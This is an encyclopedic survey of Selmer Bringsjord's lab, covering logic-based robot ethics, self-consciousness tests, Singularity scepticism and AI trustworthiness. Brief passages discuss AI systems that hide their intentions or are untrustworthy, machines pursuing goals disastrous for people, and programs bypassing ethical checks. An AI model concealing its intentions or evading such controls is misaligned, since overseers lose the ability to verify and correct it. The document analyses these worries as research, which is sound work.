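Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, show that treating "believes" or "knows" as an ordinary relation, like "is taller than", leads to false conclusions. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer. Moe owns the knife, but the detective does not know that Moe is the killer. Ordinary logic allows "Moe" to replace "the owner of the knife", since they are the same person, which gives the false conclusion that the detective knows Moe is the killer. Their theorem prover, ShadowProver, avoids this by temporarily replacing each formula about a mental state with a single symbol,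 so that nothing inside the formula can be swapped.

Bolander's (2016) comparison of such systems lists the 2008 program as Edd Hifeng, a character in the online world Second Life. It handled only one level of belief about another's belief. In more complicated versions of the task, Sally secretly sees Anne move the marble, Anne secretly sees Sally watching, and so on. *Logicist Computational Cognitive Modeling of Infinitary False Belief Tasks* (Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, 2019) reports a method that works for any number of levels. ONR and AFOSR funded the work.

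One objection is that people get lost after two or three levels. They reply that many of their college-level subjects could prove the right answer at any level. This is fair if the aim is to model careful reasoning with pencil and paper, but it shows little about how people keep track of each other's beliefs in conversation. The programs also start with a tidy description of who saw what, which a child has to work out from a confusing scene.

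### The Nao robot and the dumbing pill

In 2015 Bringsjord, Licato, Govindarajulu and two colleagues applied the same methods to self-consciousness. An earlier robot from the lab, Cogito, had passed the mirror test, in which an animal or machine must recognise its own reflection. The 2015 work used a test that the philosopher Luciano Floridi had proposed to distinguish self-conscious agents from robots.

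The experimenters used three Nao robots, which are small, commercially sold humanoids. They told the robots that two of them had received a "dumbing pill", which would stop them from speaking, and that the third had received a placebo. The pill was really a tap on the head that switched off a robot's speech. A tester then asked the robots which pill they had received.

At first no robot had enough information to answer. All three tried to say that they didn't know, but only one made a sound. That robot heard its own voice, corrected itself, and announced that it could prove it had not received the dumbing pill. The proof is that if it had received the pill, it could not have spoken, but it did. The puzzle is clever because the robot gets the evidence it needs only by trying to answer.

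According to one press report reproduced by ExpertFile, Bringsjord claimed the experiment proved that the robot had the "faintest glimmer of self-awareness". Another describes a more modest aim, to give robots a growing set of useful abilities rather than worry about whether they are conscious. The more modest description fits the evidence better. The robot represented a fact about itself and drew a correct conclusion from it, which is a real ability. But its programmers had given it the rule that silenced robots cannot speak and a way to recognise its own voice. A much simpler device could switch on a light whenever its microphone picked up its own loudspeaker, and nobody would call it self-aware.

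The result damages Floridi's test more than it damages Bringsjord's philosophy. If a robot can pass a test meant to exclude robots, either the robot is self-conscious or the test doesn't detect self-consciousness. Bringsjord holds that machines have no conscious experience, so he must conclude that the test doesn't detect the kind of self-consciousness that involves such experience.

### Automating the doctrine of double effect

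For the ONR project on moral robots, Bringsjord proposed two stages of ethical reasoning. A robot would run a very fast check on every decision, and would start slower, deeper reasoning if the check found a problem. RPI gives the example of a robot medic that finds a Marine with a broken thigh bone. He may bleed to death unless the robot applies traction, but traction will cause him extreme pain, so the robot has to decide whether it may hurt him.

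Many philosophers would answer with the doctrine of double effect, which says when an action with both good and bad effects is acceptable. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord turned the doctrine into conditions that software can check:

1. The action is not forbidden.
2. Its good effects outweigh its bad effects by more than a set amount.
3. The agent intends at least one good effect and none of the bad ones.
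4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.

The medic may apply traction, since the pain is only a side effect of stopping the bleeding. A fifth condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation, was too difficult to automate, so the researchers left it for later.

They tested the conditions on two versions of the trolley problem. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In the first, the agent can switch it to another track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can stop it by pushing one person in front of it. Both actions kill one person to save two, and both meet the first three conditions.

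The two versions differ on the fourth condition. To check it, the software removes every formula that mentions the person who would die and tests whether the other two still survive. In the first version they do, because the trolley changes tracks whether or not anyone is standing there. In the second version, nothing stops the trolley without that person, so the death was a means and the software rejects the push. Most people give the same verdicts. Checking the fourth condition took about half a second for the switch and about a twentieth of a second for the push.

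This is probably the lab's most persuasive work on ethics, because the software does more than repeat a verdict that its authors wrote into the code. But the deletion test is crude, as they admit. If someone hits a window with a bat, deleting everything involved in the blow also deletes the window, so the test can't identify what caused what. They also supplied the agent's duty to save the two people as a premise, and the system could not handle uncertainty about what would happen.

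Another problem is how the software treats missing information. The 2006 rule allowed a robot to act only if it could prove that the action was permissible. The 2017 version checks that the software *cannot* prove the action forbidden, so an action that the ethical code fails to cover now passes this check. The software must also establish that there is no proof that the agent intends harm. In the rich logics the lab uses, no program can always determine that a proof does not exist, for much the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem. This hardly matters in a simple trolley case, but in a complicated one the software may have to stop without an answer.

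The doctrine also requires access to the machine's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to enjoy killing dogs, so only the other complies. Someone who saw only the cars' behaviour could not tell which one complied. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept that their method cannot verify a complete black box, and that asking such a system about its intentions means trusting it to be honest. This is a serious limitation today, since the most capable AI systems are large neural networks whose intentions, if they have any, researchers can't reliably read.

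The lab kept extending the approach. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) lists models of weakness of will and of virtue ethics, in which character matters more than rules. According to ExpertFile's summary, another 2019 paper found that the standard doctrine fails when people can choose to sacrifice themselves, and added a version that allows for this.

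### Recent work and teaching software

Since then the lab has paid more attention to uncertainty. Deductive logic is little help when two witnesses contradict each other, since they cannot both be right and neither statement follows from the rest of the evidence. By 2024 the lab had added an inductive version of DCEC, which assigns beliefs different strengths and weighs competing arguments. The lab has also moved some way beyond pure logic. It says Obolensky's interests include large language models and related models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements.

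Bringsjord has used proof software in teaching for about as long as the lab has existed. Rensselaer students were learning logic with Arkoudas's NDL in 2006, and in 2008 the lab described Slate, a program that helps people build and check arguments. His current logic courses use a patented successor, HyperSlate. Students lay out formulas on screen and link them into a proof, and the software checks whether each step follows.

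## Public positions on the Singularity, dangerous machines and current AI, 2007 to 2026

Bringsjord has long said publicly that machines will never match the human mind but could still be very dangerous. These views are compatible, because a machine doesn't need a mind like a person's to kill people. But they rely on different ideas of a powerful machine. In his argument against the Singularity, a more powerful machine is one that can solve problems no Turing machine can solve, while in his warnings about robots, it is one that can do more in the world.

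### The argument from levels of machines

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people could design an even cleverer one, which could do the same again, until human intelligence was left far behind. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a more careful form. He wrote "AI" for machines at the human level, "AI+" for machines above it and "AI++" for machines as far above people as people are above mice:

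1. There will be AI, unless something such as a catastrophe prevents it.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++.

Bringsjord answered Chalmers in *Belief in The Singularity is Logically Brittle* (2012), and later restated his objection for Mind Matters News. With the missing steps filled in, it goes like this:

1. Any AI is a computing machine, and the ones people know how to build are Turing machines.
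2. Computability theory ranks machines by the problems they can solve. One level above Turing machines are imaginary machines with an "oracle" that correctly answers any question about halting. Extra speed never moves a machine up a level.
3. Suppose a Turing machine writes a new program and runs it. The two together still follow a fixed procedure, so together they are a Turing machine. If the new program could solve the halting problem, a Turing machine would have solved it, which is impossible.
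4. So no machine can create a machine at a higher level.
5. Greater intelligence would require a higher level, because speed isn't intelligence. Nobody thinks less of Proust for having written slowly.
6. So AI cannot create AI+, and Chalmers's second premise is false.

Step 3 is sound for programs, but a machine could also build hardware. If some physical process were uncomputable, a robot controlled by an ordinary computer might assemble a device that used it. This is awkward for Bringsjord because he thinks that people hypercompute, and if their brains do it, a robot might one day grow brain tissue that does it too. He can avoid this problem because he is not a materialist. He told Mind Matters News that he sides with Descartes and Gödel, and he was happy to grant Gödel's suggestion that the brain is a finite digital computer, since he denies that a person is identical with a brain. His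 argument then depends on rejecting materialism, which is much more controversial than any theorem about computers.

Step 5 is the weakest. Machines don't need to hypercompute to outperform people at the things that matter, such as science, persuasion, business and war. A bad chess program and a world-class one are at the same level of the hierarchy. Proust and a bad novelist are presumably at the same level as each other too, yet Bringsjord thinks Proust is far more creative. If intelligence can vary that much among people, it can vary among Turing machines, and that is enough for Chalmers's argument.

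Speed also matters more than Bringsjord allows. A machine that thought like a good scientist, but a thousand times faster, would do a century's work in about five weeks. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of the Singularity, called such a machine "weakly" superhuman because he expected real superintelligence to involve much more than speed.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the hypothesis depends on poorly supported assumptions about how fast self-improving machines would get better. This is a more promising kind of scepticism because evidence about actual progress can count for or against it, whereas such evidence cannot affect a theorem about levels.

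### The charge of faith

Bringsjord made a different complaint with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello in *Belief in the Singularity is Fideistic*, arguing that such belief rests on faith, without adequate argument or evidence. They put the Singularity in a class of weighty, unseen and temporally distant events, whose main examples in Western philosophy are the miracles of Christianity. To justify belief in such an event, they wrote, a rationalist would want a deduction from premises that are certain, and an empiricist would want evidence that makes the event probable. They added that an argument is only as strong as its weakest step.

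They argued that Chalmers's first premise fails the rationalist's test, because it is consistent to suppose that people hypercompute while both AI and the process of building it work at the level of Turing machines. In that case AI will never reach the human level, so the premise isn't certain. They found no adequate empirical case either, and complained that believers never explain how superhuman intelligence would differ from the human kind. They concluded that believers are fideists, whether or not the Singularity happens. Bringsjord went much further in the Mind Matters News interview, calling the Singularity "a mathematical impossibility".

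When Bringsjord compared the Singularity to a religious belief, he was objecting to belief without argument, not dismissing religion. He is a Christian, and he recalled telling participants at a symposium on life extension that his expectation of living forever was far more plausible than theirs, because he could at least offer an argument for God's existence.

Michael Anissimov, a writer sympathetic to the Singularity, replied that the three had given no good reason to think people exceed Turing machines, but their argument required only that people might. Vinge gave a better reply. He said that pure deduction is of little use outside mathematics, and that people who plan for the future have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. Similarly, an engineer who builds a flood wall without proof that a flood is coming isn't acting on faith.

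Vinge also noticed that the paper named a milestone that could count as evidence. A machine would have to read a simple function in ordinary mathematical notation and write a program to compute it. He thought this sounded doable with the software of 2012, at least at a level competitive with people. Today's language models do it routinely, so the empirical case is stronger than it was when the three wrote the paper.

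In a footnote to the paper, the three conceded that one kind of superintelligence is coherent and perhaps even likely: machines that break through every privacy restriction, read all the digital information on the planet and stop crimes before they happen. They said this would involve no fundamentally new ability, but it would still be enough to concern someone worried about losing control to machines.

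### Lethal robots and malicious machines

In a 2007 opinion piece, Bringsjord favoured using widespread sensors and autonomous lethal robots to defend against terrorism. This would require surveillance of most places where people gather, software that could reliably tell a terrorist from a bystander, and a government willing to let a robot kill without human approval. The lab's method of proving that an action is permissible would help only with the last requirement, and only if the robot had identified its target correctly.

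His later remarks are more cautious. In a press report reproduced by ExpertFile, he worried both about people who make machines do evil and about machines that do evil on their own, and warned that "the more powerful the robot is, the higher the stakes are." He told Mind Matters News that people in the military and intelligence services were right to resist the argument that machines should have more control because they will be wiser than people. He wanted verification first, and was "really concerned" even about machines with modest powers. These remarks don't rule out lethal robots, but they set a standard that would have been hard for the 2007 proposal to meet.

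He also defended the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) warns that a machine much cleverer than people might pursue goals that are disastrous for them. John Searle had dismissed the worry in a review, arguing that computers have no beliefs, desires or motives and so cannot be motivated to harm anyone. Bringsjord replied in 2015 with an article whose title describes it as a "refutation" of Searle on malicious machines.

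This put him in an unusual position, because he accepts Searle's Chinese Room and agrees that computers understand nothing. He therefore has to reject the inference from "not conscious" to "not malicious", and his own lab's work gives him a good reason to. In its double-effect software, an agent intends harm if the right formula about its goals follows from its knowledge base, which requires no feeling. A robot that plans and carries out a killing on that basis is as deadly as one that enjoys it. Bostrom's worry therefore still applies even if the word "malicious" is reserved for conscious beings.

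### Why creative, autonomous machines might be untrustworthy

In *Are Autonomous-and-Creative Machines Intrinsically Untrustworthy?* (2018), Bringsjord and Govindarajulu argued that they tend to be. They began with people, citing the psychologist Dan Ariely's evidence that people's talent for making up stories helps them to excuse their own dishonesty. They then tried to prove a similar principle for machines. Roughly, the proof goes:

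1. Agent *a* has a goal, tells agent *b* about it and asks *b* to do something that will help. Agent *b* agrees.
2. If *a* trusts *b*, then *a* believes that *b* wants the goal achieved and wants to do its part.
3. Agent *b* is creative, which here means that it can act in ways other agents don't expect. So it may want to surprise *a*.
4. Agent *b* is autonomous. It acts only if acting brings it the most utility, and no algorithm can settle in every case whether it does.
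5. An ideal observer knows what every agent believes and desires but cannot hypercompute. It therefore cannot work out what *b* will do, has no basis for trust, and finds *b* untrustworthy.

They demonstrated the idea with toy blocks. One agent's goal is to put block 3 on top of block 1, but block 2 is in the way, so it asks a second agent to remove block 2. When the second agent is under the first one's control, the lab's theorem prover can show that it will do as asked, and the observer trusts it. If the programmers delete the premise that the second agent believes the move is necessary, the proof fails and the observer does not trust it.

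The argument has a gap because step 2 defines trust in terms of what *b* wants, and the observer is supposed to know every agent's desires. It should therefore already know whether *b* wants to surprise *a*, though it can't know whether *b* will act. The argument also defines autonomy so strictly that only something with an oracle could have it, and Bringsjord holds that no computer has one. Read literally, the theorem applies to no machine anyone could build. And "untrustworthy" means only that the observer has no proof of good behaviour. Most human colleagues would fail that standard, and people trust them because of their record.

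The informal principle is still plausible, because an agent that chooses its own actions and is good at surprising people is hard to rely on. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu admitted that their formal version was naive and might look ad hoc. In 2016, Bringsjord had already argued with Atriya Sen that an intelligent self-driving car would need the kind of creativity that lets people improvise out of trouble, that this creativity implies autonomy, and that carmakers would also want such cars to be powerful. If so, manufacturers can't avoid the dangerous combination by leaving creativity out.

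### Ethics in the operating system

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's remedy is a rule in deontic logic that forbids machines to violate human desires in certain circumstances. Someone must specify those circumstances and ensure that the machine can't ignore the rule. The two researchers had addressed the second problem in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (2015), and the RAIR Lab published a longer treatment, *Ethical Operating Systems*, in 2018.

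An operating system is the software that controls a machine's hardware and what other programs may do. Building the ethical reasoning into it forces every command to pass through that reasoning. If the reasoning ran as a separate program, a careless engineer could leave it out, and other programs could bypass it when sending commands to the motors.

This is sensible engineering, but manufacturers would have to adopt such systems, and the hardware would have to block any replacement. The harder problem is translating between commands and actions. An operating system handles commands such as "turn motor 4 by ten degrees", while an ethical code is about actions such as pushing someone off a bridge. Some component has to recognise when the command amounts to the action in a given situation, and if that component is a neural network, the proof is only as reliable as the network.

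*Demystifying "Value Alignment"* (2018), by Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Sen, deals with where the rules come from. "Value alignment" is the common name for making AI systems pursue what people value. They proposed linking axiology, the theory of what is good or bad, to ethical principles inside a cognitive calculus. The link is necessary because a list of values isn't enough to determine what anyone must do. It would be good if a stranger gave a kidney to a dying patient, but most people don't think the stranger is obliged to. To use the approach, people would have to agree whose values to use, write them down, say how to weigh them against each other, and state the rules that turn them into duties. The advantage is that anyone could inspect the result, which is hard to do with values a neural network has learned from examples.

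### Machine learning and language models

Bringsjord has always had a low opinion of machine learning. In *Do Machine-Learning Machines Learn?*, written for a 2017 conference, he and three colleagues answered no. His fullest public remarks are in the Mind Matters News interview. It appeared in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, but he gives his age as 62, so he was probably speaking in 2021.

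Bringsjord divided the field into "shallow" AI, which computes any function that involves a trace of intelligence, and "real" AI, which matches or exceeds people. He classed machine learning as shallow and expected it to reach a dead end. It produces a black box that uses numbers to approximate a function, such as one that determines whether a photograph contains a cat. He thought it appealed to people because it seemed to spare them the work of stating a problem precisely.

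To his credit, he made specific predictions, but several were wrong. He said a machine had "no chance" of answering this question and explaining its answer: if Ryan has three apples and Jonathan has five, how many more would bring the total to the seventh prime number? The answer is nine, because they have eight apples and the seventh prime is 17. Current language models solve such problems easily and explain the steps.

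Bringsjord's more interesting objection was that any sentence might occur in any context, so he suspected that no algorithm could work out what a sentence means in every case. For example, "The camera ate the mouse" sounds absurd, but makes sense if someone has just asked a cameraman whether he filmed the mouse that ran past. The title of a 2022 paper he wrote with James Hendler and others includes the word "Uncomputable!" Even if he is right, the result may not matter much in conversation, because people don't understand every sentence in every context either. He was more optimistic about common sense than many critics of AI, and expected machines to acquire the necessary background knowledge.

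In *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023), his former collaborator Konstantine Arkoudas tested a later model, OpenAI's GPT-4, on 21 problems in areas such as arithmetic, logic and planning, and examined its answers in detail. He found flashes of brilliance among elementary mistakes and contradictions, and concluded that the model was "utterly incapable of reasoning". The paper recorded real failures, but it is now mainly of historical interest because it covers only one model in one year.

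### The planned debate with William Rapaport

Rapaport, Bringsjord's longest-running opponent, argues the "yes" side in his June 2022 draft of *Will AI Succeed?* Bringsjord was to write the "no" side, and each was to add a reply. In July 2026 Bringsjord's homepage still listed *Will AI Match (or Even Exceed?) Human Intelligence?*, apparently the same book under a new title, as forthcoming.

Rapaport answers "yes", but argues only that there is no known logical or mathematical reason why AI won't succeed, where success means showing that cognition is computable. AI would fail completely only if *every* aspect of cognition were uncomputable, and researchers have already shown that many are computable. It could fail in part if one essential aspect were uncomputable. As candidates, he considers consciousness in general, the felt quality of experiences such as pain, and the ability to do mathematics.

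Rapaport imagines a computer with a pressure sensor. When the user hits it, its friendly manner turns curt. When he logs in the next day, it remembers him and complains that he hurt it. Rapaport asks whether receiving the sensor's signal might *be* the computer's feeling of pain. Bringsjord would answer that the computer feels nothing. The example gives him little reason to change his mind, since a programmer could produce the same complaint with a few lines of code.

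Rapaport's most original point is that "cognition" is an informal notion. A proof needs precise terms, so nobody can prove that cognition as a whole is uncomputable without first formalising some part of it. Bringsjord can fairly reply that the halting problem is already precise, and that his modal argument needs only the claim that a person could possibly solve it. Their remaining disagreement is about whether that claim is true.

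### The mathematics of 2026

Bringsjord told Mind Matters News that people who think mathematical reasoning is algorithmic should produce the algorithm, so that machines could make meaningful contributions to mathematics. He said this had "never happened", and predicted that no machine would ever pass the Lovelace Test at the frontiers of mathematics, logic or game theory and that a well-trained human mind would always be "unbeatable".

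This has now happened. OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central conjectures of analysis. In December an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026). The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself. The model constructed an operator that does not. Computer proof checkers have confirmed both results.

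These results refute the claim that machines contribute nothing to mathematics. They also make it very hard to maintain that trained human minds are unbeatable in mathematics, since specialists had worked on both problems for decades. It is less clear whether the machines pass the Lovelace Test. In the interview Bringsjord added that the product must be remarkable and not anticipated by anything earlier, and the proofs seem to meet this condition. He could still deny that the machines baffled their designers, because he thinks engineers who choose the data and set up the training know what is inside the system.

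The invariant subspace result also damages one of his arguments. He told Mind Matters News that reasoning about infinite structures can't be algorithmic, because an algorithm is finite and an infinite object won't fit inside it. But the Anthropic model reasoned successfully about infinite-dimensional spaces in a five-page paper. Mathematicians do the same by writing finite sentences about an infinite object and drawing conclusions in finite steps, without holding the object in their heads.

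He had also argued inductively that, after repeated failure, AI researchers should seriously consider that they cannot reach their goal, and that refusing to consider this would be fanaticism or superstition. By the same standard, repeated success should count against his view.

The new theorem-proving systems don't refute Bringsjord's hypercomputation thesis, which holds that people can do something no Turing machine could do even with unlimited time. No number of theorems proved by machines could show that people can't do this. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so a simple program could list all such strings in order, check each one, and eventually find every theorem that has a proof from the chosen axioms, though it might take longer than the age of the universe. A Turing machine could therefore always find these proofs in principle, and the new systems have made finding them practical.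 Bringsjord drew the same distinction when he discussed quantum computers, which he said might make infeasible problems feasible but could never solve impossible ones.
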